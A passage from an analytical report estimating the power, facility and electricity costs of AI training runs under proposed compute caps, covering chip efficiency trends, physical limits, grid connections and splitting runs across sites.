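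Solar suits a small buyer better, because its cost per kilowatt-hour hardly changes with size. In eastern Colorado, it is cheaper than gas for sites below about 30 megawatts. But the buyer needs almost all the money at the start, so its cost of capital matters. Raising the discount rate from 3% to 12% changes the cost of solar power by 27–43%, more than any other factor in the model. A startup or a poorer government that borrows at high rates would pay more than Google for the same panels. It may also struggle to borrow at all, since lenders are wary of a type of project that nobody has completed at scale.

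Most of these obstacles disappear at the size of the reference run. A developer could supply its 0.42-megawatt load with one or two ordinary generators instead of a large turbine. At the rental prices Baranko and his co-authors quote, that would cost around $290,000 for the whole run.

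## Whether power costs per unit of compute fall with chip prices

The cost floor of about $290,000 for the reference run applies only to H100s, and it falls as chips do more work per watt. Power can become the main cost of training only if chips get cheaper faster than they get more efficient.

If price-performance grows at a yearly rate p and energy efficiency at a rate e, the ratio of infrastructure cost to hardware cost changes each year by a factor of

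(1 + p) / (1 + e)

If the two rates are equal, the ratio stays the same and the whole bill falls as fast as the price of computation. If p is higher, the bill still shrinks, but infrastructure makes up a growing share of it. The dollar cost of infrastructure stops falling only if efficiency stops improving, or if building and electricity prices rise as fast as efficiency does.

### The two growth rates

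Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the higher of the two common estimates of efficiency growth. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper Epoch AI prepared for EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, says the 40% figure is based on only nine widely used AI chips and could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. The lower estimate, 26% a year, is based on more than 47 chips released between 2010 and 2023. The larger sample makes it statistically more reliable, but it includes many chips that nobody would choose for a large training run.

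Newer chips give differing rates of improvement in energy efficiency. Nvidia's B200 does 62% more work per watt than the H100, which started shipping two years earlier, a gain of 27% a year. Google's TPU v6 improved on the TPU v5e by 67% in just over a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, still gives 40% a year, but it also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which works out to 29% a year. It puts the B200 at about three times the efficiency of the A100 from 2020, or 32% a year. A rate of around 30% therefore fits Nvidia's recent chips best. The energy efficiency of computing in general has grown at about that rate since 2000, down from 55% a year in the second half of the twentieth century.

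Nvidia's own claims are much higher. According to Epoch AI, the company claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, the B200's generation. Nvidia had earlier claimed a 25-fold gain for the B200 over the H100, but only for certain kinds of inference (running a finished model). For large training runs, EPRI recommends comparing peak speeds, which gives the 62% figure. That is far below the factor of 4.5 required for Jensen Huang's argument against free chips to hold.

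The price-performance of AI chips has grown faster in recent years. Cottier and colleagues used an older estimate of 38% a year. Epoch AI now finds 49% a year since 2023, with a likely range of 36% to 66%, after dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then close to 100% as buyers switched to Blackwell. This record is short, covering three years and one big change of chip generation. Since the early 2010s, price-performance has grown 32% a year, doubling about every two and a half years, so 40% is a reasonable middle value for a long projection.

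Chip and power costs per unit of compute follow similar trends because the trends mostly have the same cause. A chip's price doesn't fall much while it remains on sale. The H100's price, for example, fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Buyers get cheaper computation mainly by moving to newer chips, which cost more but do far more work, and the same design changes usually reduce the energy used per computation. Epoch AI finds that, as a result, the number of watts added per dollar of chip spending has stayed roughly flat.

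The match is looser over a single generation. The GB200 system, which uses Blackwell chips, delivers 76% more performance per dollar than the H100 did at its 2025 price, close to the 62% gain in performance per watt. But it delivers 2.2 times the performance per dollar of the H100 at its early 2023 price, so a dollar of Blackwell chips drew about a third more power than a dollar of H100s bought then.

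Profit margins can also make the trends in chip prices and power costs diverge. Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, without a markup as large as Nvidia's. If Nvidia cut its prices, hardware would become cheaper without using less power.

### Lower-precision arithmetic

Halving the number of bits in each operation roughly doubles a chip's speed at about the same price and power. The costs of chips, buildings and electricity per FLOP therefore each fall by about half, and their shares of the total stay about the same.

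Neither of the main growth rates includes much of this gain. The 40% rate for energy efficiency is based on chips' performance in 16-bit arithmetic. For price-performance, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision shows no improvement on this measure.

EPRI adds the gain separately. It takes 33% a year, the average of the two efficiency estimates, and assumes that developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training within five years. If that doubles efficiency, the overall rate becomes

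(1.33^5 × 2)^(1/5) − 1 = about 52% a year

EPRI cautions that developers may not get the full doubling, because shorter numbers can make training less accurate and may leave chips idle more often. The gain is also temporary, since AI number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. For the reference run, moving from 16 bits to 4 could cut every cost by at most a factor of four. A treaty that counted shorter operations as fractions of a FLOP would remove most of that saving.

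### The reference run in ten years

The projections below start from the reference run on H100s, with construction priced at the global average. The run uses 970 megawatt-hours and costs about $936,000, including $250,000 for the facility and electricity. The projections assume that servers and networks improve at the same rate as chips and that electricity prices stay flat. The totals include maintenance, staff and taxes, which fall in proportion to power use.

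| Yearly growth in price-performance and efficiency | Electricity used | Chips and servers | Facility and electricity | Total cost | Facility and electricity share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 970 MWh | $650,000 | $250,000 | $936,000 | 27% |
| 40% and 40% | 34 MWh | $22,000 | $9,000 | $32,000 | 27% |
| 40% and 26% | 96 MWh | $22,000 | $25,000 | $51,000 | 49% |
| 49% and 26% | 96 MWh | $12,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 | 61% |
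| 40% and 26%, construction prices up 7% a year | 96 MWh | $22,000 | $41,000 | $67,000 | 61% |
| 40% and 26%, but no efficiency gains after year five | 305 MWh | $22,000 | $79,000 | $113,000 | 70% |

If both grow at 40%, the run becomes 29 times cheaper and the cost shares don't change. If efficiency grows at only 26%, the facility and electricity rise to nearly half of the bill, but the bill is still 18 times smaller than today's. A rising infrastructure share is therefore poor evidence that a capped run will stay expensive.

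Rising construction prices slow the decline but don't stop it. At 7% a year, JLL's global average, a watt of facility capacity costs almost twice as much after ten years. But the run needs a tenth as many watts, so its facility cost falls from $169,000 to $33,000. At the 11% a year that Cushman & Wakefield found in North America, the whole run would cost about $82,000. Construction prices would have to rise 26% a year to cancel the slower efficiency trend. The 7% and 11% include general inflation, which Epoch AI's price-performance figure excludes, so these cases somewhat overstate the effect of construction prices.

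At a higher cap of 10^27 FLOP, every cost is a thousand times larger, so with 40% and 26% growth the cost of a run falls from $936 million to about $51 million in ten years. If computing equipment were free, the run would cost about $286 million today and $28 million at the end of that period. By then, many ordinary firms could afford to reach a cap that only governments and large companies can afford to reach today.

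A buyer of new chips in 2026 has already made some of this progress, because the projection starts with a chip from 2022.

Everything in a data center other than the chips uses more than half of the power and may not improve as fast as the chips do. According to EPRI, it is unclear whether the other equipment in servers and clusters will need less power in later generations. Removing all of that overhead would save as much energy as two to three years of normal progress in chips.

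Cooling and power conversion have less room to improve. The industry's average PUE fell from 2.2 in 2010 to 1.55 in 2022, and it can't go below 1. Going from 1.4 to Google's average of 1.1 would be a one-time saving of about a fifth of the power. Raising utilization could save more, since most large runs achieve only 30–40%, but EPRI finds no clear trend in utilization over time.

### Physical limits on efficiency

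Efficiency can't improve forever with the present kind of chip. In Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, the limit comes from two unavoidable uses of energy in CMOS, the transistor technology behind nearly all modern processors. A chip uses energy to switch its transistors and to charge the tiny wires between them:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per meter × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

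Capacitance measures how much charge a wire takes up. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, and a reliable transistor needs perhaps ten to a hundred times more per switch. The number of switches depends on the design. A simple 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which around 30 switch in a typical operation, but control circuits could raise the number to 3,000 in a real chip.

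Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a plausible range and drew many random combinations. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule at 4-bit precision. They assume that the energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That gives 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule at 16-bit precision, about 200 times what the H100 achieves. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five in either direction, so the true limit could be from 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

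Even the low end of the range is high enough for the ten-year projection, which requires a 29-fold gain if the annual improvement is 40% and a tenfold gain if it is 26%. At the central estimate, the faster trend would reach the limit after about 16 years and the slower one after about 23.

Progress could slow long before that. Wires probably account for most of the energy a modern chip uses while computing, and their capacitance per meter has not improved since at least 2007. A 2022 industry roadmap forecasts no improvement by 2037 either. It also forecasts that the spacing between transistor gates will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometers by then, and that the voltage will fall from roughly 0.7 volts today to about 0.6. If wires shorten in proportion to the gate spacing, the energy needed to charge each one would fall by only about 40% in fifteen years. Nearly all of the gain in the projection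 would have to come from better designs that use fewer transistors and wires for each operation.

Chips can probably still become somewhat more energy-efficient. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it can perform per clock cycle, while a bare multiplier needs around 4,800. Many of the additional transistors handle other number formats or control the chip. A more specialized chip could leave some of them out, but it would be useful for fewer tasks. The 30% yearly efficiency gain since 2000 also continued through earlier slowdowns in transistor technology.

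The last row of the table shows what would happen if efficiency stopped improving after five years while computing hardware kept getting cheaper. The facility, electricity and upkeep would then set a cost floor of about $90,000, less than a third of what they cost today.

Ho and colleagues point out that their limit caps the number of operations a fixed budget can buy "so long as power remains expensive", but the cap is very high. With 200 times the H100's efficiency, the facility and electricity for the reference run would cost about $1,200, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost $1.2 million. With 40 times the efficiency, the larger run would cost about $6 million. The physical limit therefore sets a minimum cost, but it is far too low to keep a government out. The estimate excludes some technologies that might use less energy, such as analog chips, optical connections, and reversible circuits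 that recover part of the energy from each switch.

### If chip prices stop falling

Chips might also stop getting cheaper. The most expensive part of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Three companies make most of it. In December 2025, an executive at one of them, Micron, called the gap between demand and supply the largest in 25 years. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is reducing the memory specifications of its 2027 flagship chip because memory is scarce and getting more expensive.

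A shortage like this would weaken the case for a power floor. If price-performance stopped improving for ten years while efficiency grew 26% a year, the reference run would still cost about $680,000, but the facility and electricity would make up only 4% of that. Chips would keep the run expensive, and a state with cheap power would gain almost nothing from it. The slow growth of 2023 and early 2024 shows that price-performance can stall for more than a year, though growth recovered once Blackwell reached the market.

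### Buyers with older or weaker chips

A developer benefits from these trends only if it can buy the new chips. Epoch AI's comparisons imply that an A100 does a little over half as much work per watt as an H100. The reference run would need about 1.8 GWh on A100s, and the facility and electricity would cost roughly $460,000 instead of $250,000.

Old chips can cost more to use than new ones, even when the old chips are free. If price-performance grows 40% a year and energy efficiency grows 26%, then after about four years, a training run on newly bought chips would cost less than housing and powering free H100s for the same work. If the owner's building would otherwise be empty, it would take about seven years for new chips to become cheaper.

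Export controls prevent some buyers from upgrading. The H20, which Nvidia made for China under those rules, delivered about a third as much performance per dollar as an H100. A developer limited to H20s would pay roughly three times as much for chips to get the same performance, which matters far more than any difference in electricity prices.

Chinese chips have a similar problem. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares a 400-megawatt site full of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems in China with an American site full of Nvidia GB200s. A CloudMatrix draws about four times as much power as a GB200 rack but does only about twice as much work, so the Chinese site delivers about half as much computation. Its costs per unit of computation are higher in every category:

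| Cost | China | United States | Extra cost in China per unit of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $4.2 billion | $5.6 billion | 44% |
| Construction | $2.4 billion | $4 billion | 16% |
| Electricity | 6 cents per kWh | 9 cents per kWh | 29% |

ChinaTalk bases the amount of work on memory speed, and its hardware prices are uncertain. It also assumes that Huawei could supply enough systems to fill the site, which is doubtful given memory shortages. But the comparison suggests that inefficient chips can cancel out the savings from cheap Chinese power and construction, and that the chips' price is still the larger disadvantage.

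Huawei's chips look somewhat better at a working site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data center in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, compared with about 1.45 for an actual H100. On such hardware, at the Chinese construction cost of $7.1 million per megawatt and 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the facility and electricity for the reference run would cost about $238,000, slightly less than the $250,000 for H100s. At the 11 cents implied by McKinsey's figures for China, they would cost about $308,000. Both estimates assume the same 40% utilization, although Huawei's software is less mature and probably leaves its chips idle more often.

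Power use per unit of computation may not fall at that site. Epoch AI projects that by early 2028 the site will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s on 351 megawatts, or about 2.5 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between 2026 and 2028, but Epoch AI expects the chips' manufacturer, SMIC, to fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the gain would have to come from putting more silicon into each chip, which generally raises its power use.

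Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia in chip performance until at least 2030. If Huawei's energy efficiency lags by the same amount, a buyer limited to its chips would need two to four times as much power per FLOP as a buyer of Nvidia's latest chips. A constant lag would delay the fall in that buyer's power costs per FLOP by a few years. Power would become a lasting floor only if Chinese chips stopped becoming more efficient, and only for buyers limited to those chips.

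## How many megawatts a run at the cap needs

Carnegie's delay estimates are for a 100-megawatt site, and most news about AI and electricity is about sites of a gigawatt or more. A training run at a cap may need far less power than either kind of site.

Gigawatt sites also do much more than train one model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each took about a third of AI's electricity. EPRI adds that a training run may occupy only part of its data center.

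### Four caps in megawatts

The table below extends the reference run to four possible caps, assuming each run lasts 100 days. That length is realistic because, according to EPRI, GPT-4 reportedly took 90 to 100 days to train, and Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama model in 90.

| Cap | H100s needed | Power with H100s | Power with GB200s | Comparable load | Likely connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
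| 10^24 FLOP | 289 | 0.4 MW | 0.23 MW | A large supermarket, or 400 American homes | A transformer on the local network |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,890 | 4 MW | 2.3 MW | A large hospital, or 4,000 homes | A medium-voltage line, perhaps a dedicated one |
| 10^26 FLOP | 28,900 | 40 MW | 23 MW | A town with 40,000 homes | The site's own substation on a high-voltage line |
| 10^27 FLOP | 289,000 | 400 MW | 230 MW | A city with 400,000 homes, or a third of the Maaden aluminum smelter in Saudi Arabia | A large substation on the main transmission grid, often with new lines |

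The home counts use Epoch AI's estimate that a gigawatt supplies about a million homes. The connections are typical, but the limits of each type vary by country and utility.

The GB200 column is based on Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025), which allows 196 kilowatts for a rack of 72 chips, including cooling and other overhead. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 1.6 of these racks would reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days and need 0.32 megawatts at their full rating. The same method gives 0.55 megawatts for H100 servers at their full rating, so the GB200s need about 58% as much power. The table multiplies the H100s' average power by that ratio. EPRI's comparison of the two generations gives a similar result, 0.25 megawatts. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could halve the power in both columns.

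Allowing for peak demand raises the power needed for the smallest run to between 0.43 megawatts (using EPRI's 1.5 kilowatts of capacity per H100) and almost 0.6 megawatts (using the servers' maximum rating). Neither increase changes the type of connection it needs.

The wait for a connection is much longer for runs near the bottom of the table. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs more than 200 megawatts on either chip, and Epoch AI reports that American connection requests above that size take more than 55 months to process.

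### A measured run near the lowest cap

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published unusually full records of a training run close to 10^24 FLOP. The run produced the base version of the larger of its open Olmo 3 language models, which has 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the run took 1,120,912 H100-hours and 1.51 GWh of electricity.

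The amount of computation follows from the size of the model and of its training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. Two of them process the token and four work out how to adjust the parameter. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report 5.5 trillion tokens for the main stage of training. The later stages of the base model add about 0.34 trillion, so the total is

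6 × 32 billion × 5.84 trillion = about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Morrison and colleagues count 6 trillion tokens in the main stage, which would raise the total to 1.2 × 10^24. On either count, the run would have slightly exceeded the limit in MIRI's treaty.

| For 10^24 FLOP | Reference run | Olmo 3 32B, scaled |
|---|---|---|
| H100-hours | 694,000 | 920,000–1,000,000 |
| Average share of peak speed | 40% | 28–30% |
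| Power per chip | 1.4 kW | 1.35 kW |
| Electricity | 0.97 GWh | 1.24–1.35 GWh |
| Power over 100 days | 0.40 MW | 0.52–0.56 MW |

Power per chip is nearly the same in both columns, but the agreement is only partly an independent check. Morrison and colleagues measured the chips' own power, then multiplied it by 1.74 to account for other computing equipment and by 1.2 for the building. The factor of 1.74 comes from Epoch AI, whose estimates also helped test the reference run's figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

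Most of the difference is in speed. The chips reached about 41% of their peak while training, close to the assumed 40%, but Ettinger and colleagues lost time to crashes, restarts and other engineering problems. The rule of six operations per parameter leaves out some of the arithmetic, so the true average was probably a little above 30%. A late entrant should still plan for at least a quarter more electricity than the reference run uses.

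A less experienced team may use its chips less efficiently. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a "sovereign" model of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP whose developers achieved 21% of peak speed in the main stage of training and 8% in a later one. At 21%, a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days would take about 550 H100s and up to 0.77 megawatts. That is nearly twice the figure in the table but still a small load for a utility.

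The connection also powers experiments and the generation of training data, not just the final run. With these included, the whole Olmo 3 family used about 12.3 GWh, equal to an average of 1.4 megawatts over a year.

The estimates are also close for larger runs. EPRI estimates that training xAI's Grok 3 took about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, for which the table implies 160 megawatts over 100 days. The cluster had a peak capacity of around 150 megawatts, and the run may have lasted about 120 days. GPT-4 took roughly a twentieth of that computation but drew 22 megawatts, nearly three times what H100s would have needed, because OpenAI trained it on an earlier generation of chips.

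### Trading megawatts for months

A grid connection limits how fast a run can compute, but the cap applies to total computation, so a developer with half the power can still reach the cap by training for twice as long. On the assumptions of the reference run, one megawatt produces 10^24 FLOP in about 40 days, 10^25 FLOP in 13 months and 10^26 FLOP in 11 years.

MIRI's example of 16 H100s, the most that its treaty would leave unmonitored, is an extreme case of this trade. The chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 730 days and draw about 22 kilowatts, which a large house or a small shop could supply. The example assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which makes each chip about 2.5 times as fast as in the reference run. The treaty text by Scher and colleagues counts each 8-bit operation as a full FLOP. The 16 chips would need five years at the speed of the reference run and about seven at the average speed of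 the Olmo 3 run.

MIRI calls even 730 days "unprecedentedly long" for a training run and thinks someone might detect it. The longest run EPRI found among recent large models was 180 days, for Falcon-180B.

Developers avoid long runs mainly because chips and methods improve in the meantime. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants as much computation as possible by a certain date. A later start buys better chips but leaves less time to use them. If price-performance grows at a continuous rate g, a run of L years produces computation in proportion to

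L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI used a rate of 0.281, or about 32% a year, and found a best length of 3.55 years. Better algorithms also reward a later start, so including them shortens the best length. EPRI cites a limit of 14 to 15 months from a 2022 analysis, and Epoch AI now puts it at about nine months.

Under a cap, better chips no longer allow a larger run, so a developer that starts late can save money but can't overtake the others. MIRI's treaty would also restrict research on algorithms, which would remove much of the reason to wait for better ones.

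The developer may still want to finish as early as possible on the connection it has. If it waits w years for more efficient chips, it will finish after

w + L × e^(−gw) years

where L is now the length of the run on today's chips and g is the growth rate of energy efficiency. Waiting brings the finish forward only if L is more than 1/g. At the 30% a year that fits Nvidia's recent chips, that is about 3.8 years. A developer whose run would take one or two years should therefore start at once, while one facing the 11-year run above should wait for better chips or find more power.

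Long runs have other drawbacks that a cap does not remove. If an error in the data or code appears halfway through, the developer loses fifty days in a 100-day run and a year in a two-year run. The experiments that must come before the run also take longer on the same small connection. Commercial developers have a further reason to hurry, because the leading companies have been releasing new models every couple of months, according to EPRI.

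### Splitting a run across sites

A developer that can't get enough power in one place can divide the run among several. In an October 2025 study, Epoch AI examined a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run split among 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and a 4,800-kilometer ring of optical fiber would connect the sites. Together they would hold about 51,000 GB200 racks and complete 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days.

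Every site keeps a full copy of the model and processes a share of each batch of training text in proportion to its computing power. It then computes the gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter. The sites add up their gradients by passing them around the ring, and all make the same adjustment before starting the next batch.

The training text can be stored at each site in advance, so almost all the data sent between sites during training is gradients. Their size depends on the model, which Epoch AI assumes has 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, that is about 1.1 petabits (1.1 million gigabits) per batch. The run has about 1.8 million batches, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch AI wanted communication to add no more than 5% to that time, or about a quarter of a second.

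- **Distance:** Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometers of fiber.
- **Volume:** At 6 petabits per second, the gradients take about 190 milliseconds to send. That is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

Together they come to about 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips sat idle for that time, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

The network would cost about $410 million: $290 million to lay the fiber and $120 million for switches. Epoch AI compares this with roughly $90 billion for the data centers and $150 billion for the racks, so the network adds less than 1% to the cost of construction.

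Companies already split training across distant data centers on a smaller scale. Google has trained Gemini models across data centers in more than one metropolitan area, according to EPRI, and Nvidia has tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model with two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. But more links mean more points of failure, and the developer needs permits and skilled workers in many places. Future training methods might also need more communication than long-distance links can carry. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single sites up to about a gigawatt and to split their clusters above 10 gigawatts.

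Of the four caps in the table, only 10^27 FLOP gives a developer much reason to split a run. Ten sites of about 40 megawatts could share it, each below FERC's 50-megawatt threshold for large loads. Laying a 1,000-kilometer ring of fiber to connect them would cost about $53 million at Epoch AI's price of about $53,000 per kilometer. Building the sites would cost about $4.7 billion at the global average construction price.

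Smaller runs need much less communication. The gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model is about 512 gigabits. A 100-day run the size of Olmo 3's would process a batch of 8 million tokens every 12 seconds. A single 800-gigabit optical channel could send the gradient in 0.64 seconds, which would add about 5% to the run. But a trench costs the same for one channel as for thousands, and digging 100 kilometers would cost five times as much as the reference run. Splitting a run of this size therefore makes sense only over existing fiber.

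Some groups train over the ordinary internet instead. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes DiLoCo, a method in which each participant processes up to 500 batches before sharing its results. This cuts communication by a factor of up to 500, but the participants' copies of the model drift apart, and the final model is somewhat worse. Going from one participant to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5.

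A developer can normally make up for that loss by training longer, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP would prevent this, and a model trained up to the cap would be only about as good as one from an ordinary run of 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The loss grows with the number of participants, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that it would reach a factor of six with 10,000 participants.

The largest training runs over the internet that Epoch AI found had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, just below MIRI's limit of 10^24. Templar, the largest active network in December 2025, ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, which would reach that limit in 13 days. A developer at the lowest cap may therefore not need its own site. MIRI's treaty would still apply, because Scher and colleagues treat chips that work together over a network as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would have to find the chips.

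### Runs without a cap

The largest training runs use far more power because developers have increased computation faster than chips have become efficient. EPRI's forecast rests on a simple relationship:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

The compute used in the largest runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. EPRI assumes that this continues, that efficiency improves by 33–52% a year, and that runs get 10–20% longer each year. Runs have lengthened faster than that in the past, but EPRI expects competition to slow the trend. Under these assumptions, the power needed grows by a factor of about 2.6 a year, with a likely range of 2.2 to 2.9.

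The largest runs drew 100 to 150 megawatts in 2025. At the growth rates EPRI considered, one run would draw 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply that much power, and it thinks the higher rates are less likely to be achievable. It also expects growth in compute to slow, almost certainly by the 2030s.

The compute for a run at a fixed cap does not grow, so its power needs fall as efficiency improves. If efficiency improves by 33% a year and the run still lasts 100 days, the power needed for 10^27 FLOP would fall from 230 megawatts with GB200s to about 55 megawatts after five years. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then need about 55 kilowatts.

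The largest sites already exceed every row of the table. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It reached the equivalent of 300,000 H100s in June 2025, enough for 10^27 FLOP in just under 100 days at 40% utilization. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That makes Colossus 2 equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. It could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 25 days. Its chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in 36 minutes, though no developer could spread such a small run efficiently over so many chips.

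## Which late entrants can get the power

Whether a late entrant can get power depends first on how much it needs. On H100s, 1 megawatt is enough to finish the reference run in about 40 days. A 100-day run needs about 40 megawatts for 10^26 FLOP and about 400 megawatts for 10^27 FLOP.

A startup, a university or a small ministry could manage a 1-megawatt site. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told The National (2025) that a megawatt could support a mid-sized language model for an entire country. Some utilities connect smaller loads almost immediately. Dubai's utility, for example, connects commercial customers of up to 150 kilowatts within five days, according to EnterpriseAM. A 150-kilowatt connection is enough for 107 H100s, which would complete the reference run in nine months.

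A 40-megawatt data center is a project for a large company or a government. In Cairo, the Emirati company Khazna and a local partner planned a 25-megawatt data center for $250 million, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE could invest billions of dollars in overseas data centres*. If H100s used all 25 megawatts, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 160 days.

A 400-megawatt site would be large even for a rich country with a young data-center industry. Saudi Arabia's 58 data centers used 2.8 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Energy*. That is an average of 320 megawatts for the whole country.

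Even a small entrant can face a long wait for power where the grid is short of capacity. In West London, data centers took so much of the grid's capacity that new homes and businesses had to wait for connections, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). A 1-megawatt training site would probably have had to wait too. Its owner could usually go elsewhere, though, because training doesn't have to happen near the model's users.

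### Two sets of waiting times

Published waiting times for larger sites seem to conflict. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how long it takes to get power to a 100-megawatt site in each of ten countries. Many of the connection queues they list from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and local news outlets are much longer than these estimates.

| Place | Time to power in the Carnegie model | Reported connection queue |
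|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months | – |
| United States | 24 months | 1–3 years (California 3) |
| United Kingdom | 34 months | 5–7 years |
| South Korea | 40 months | – |
| Germany | 42 months | Up to 7 years |
| Netherlands | – | Up to 10 years |
| Kanto, Japan (the Tokyo region) | – | More than 5 years |
| Spain | – | 3–5 years |
| Italy and Malaysia | – | Under 3 years |
| Queensland, Australia | – | More than 2 years |

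The queue times cover only the wait for a grid connection, while the Carnegie figures also include sites that start sooner by running on their own generators. The Carnegie figures are based on a favorable part of each country, such as Texas in the United States. Waits of "up to" seven or ten years are for the most congested places.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their estimates and the IEA's broadly consistent, with the IEA's slightly higher. That is true for the United States, but the IEA's figure for the British queue is about twice their estimate. A grid connection takes roughly three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere in Britain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate-to-low confidence in their estimates outside the United States, so a difference of a few months between two countries means little.

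How long a late entrant waits for power depends on whether the local grid has spare capacity. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) gives usual times of 18 to 36 months to build a data center and 5 to 10 years to complete a grid project. A developer that finds spare capacity waits mainly for the data center to be built, while one that needs new transmission lines has to wait for the grid project. In the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), a study of planned sites found that grid limits could delay around 20% of the data-center capacity due by 2030, so most new sites would avoid the worst queues.

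Short queues can also grow. Malaysia's queue is under three years, but the IEA expects data centers to cause up to a fifth of the growth in the country's electricity demand to 2030. Some of that demand comes from Singapore, where shortages of land and power have pushed developers across the border.

### The effect of location on price

Countries differ more in waiting time than in cost. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* finds that the total cost of building and running a 100-megawatt site is similar in the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Buildings are cheaper in the UAE, while the United States has cheaper energy, a more favorable climate and a more experienced industry.

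GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, treats its estimates as provisional because nobody had yet built a site of that size in the UAE. The estimates also leave out differences in how long it takes to connect large sites to power. In the Carnegie model, which includes those differences, a site in the UAE is worth about 3.5% more than an American one. The UAE's advantage therefore seems to come from connecting sites faster, at least before subsidies.

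The range is wider in McKinsey's comparison, in which a site in London costs nearly twice as much to build and power as one in eastern China. Electricity costs 1.9 times as much in London, which explains nearly 60% of the gap. Singapore's heat raises cooling costs, and stricter requirements for backup equipment raise costs in Britain and northern Sweden.

For a run of 10^26 FLOP, which uses about 97 gigawatt-hours, choosing London over Shanghai would add roughly $17 million. Using the chips would cost about $65 million in either city, if the buyer could get the same chips. A government that wanted the model could pay the difference. Alshehri and colleagues similarly found that the cost of a Saudi data center depends more on how busy and efficient its hardware is than on the price of electricity.

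### China and the Gulf

Chinese developers can get enough power for training runs as large as any of the proposed caps would allow, so their main difficulty is getting chips. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s, could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a year at 40% utilization. The government is also steering new data centers to western regions with abundant energy, according to McKinsey. A smaller Chinese company would find it easier to get a grid connection there than tens of thousands of Huawei's chips.

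The UAE can add power quickly because officials can tell state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects. According to Epoch AI, land clearing for OpenAI's Stargate UAE began in June 2025. Epoch projected that the first two buildings would be running about 18 months later, in December 2026, but it based that projection on a satellite image from November 2025, before war reached the Gulf.

The UAE still needs American permission to import the chips. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* reports that a deal between the two governments lets the Emirati company G42 and its American partners import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 keeps a fifth of them, or 100,000. If these were GB200s, they could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in just under four months. G42's share of one year's quota would therefore let the UAE reach the highest of the proposed caps, but the US government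 could stop the next shipment.

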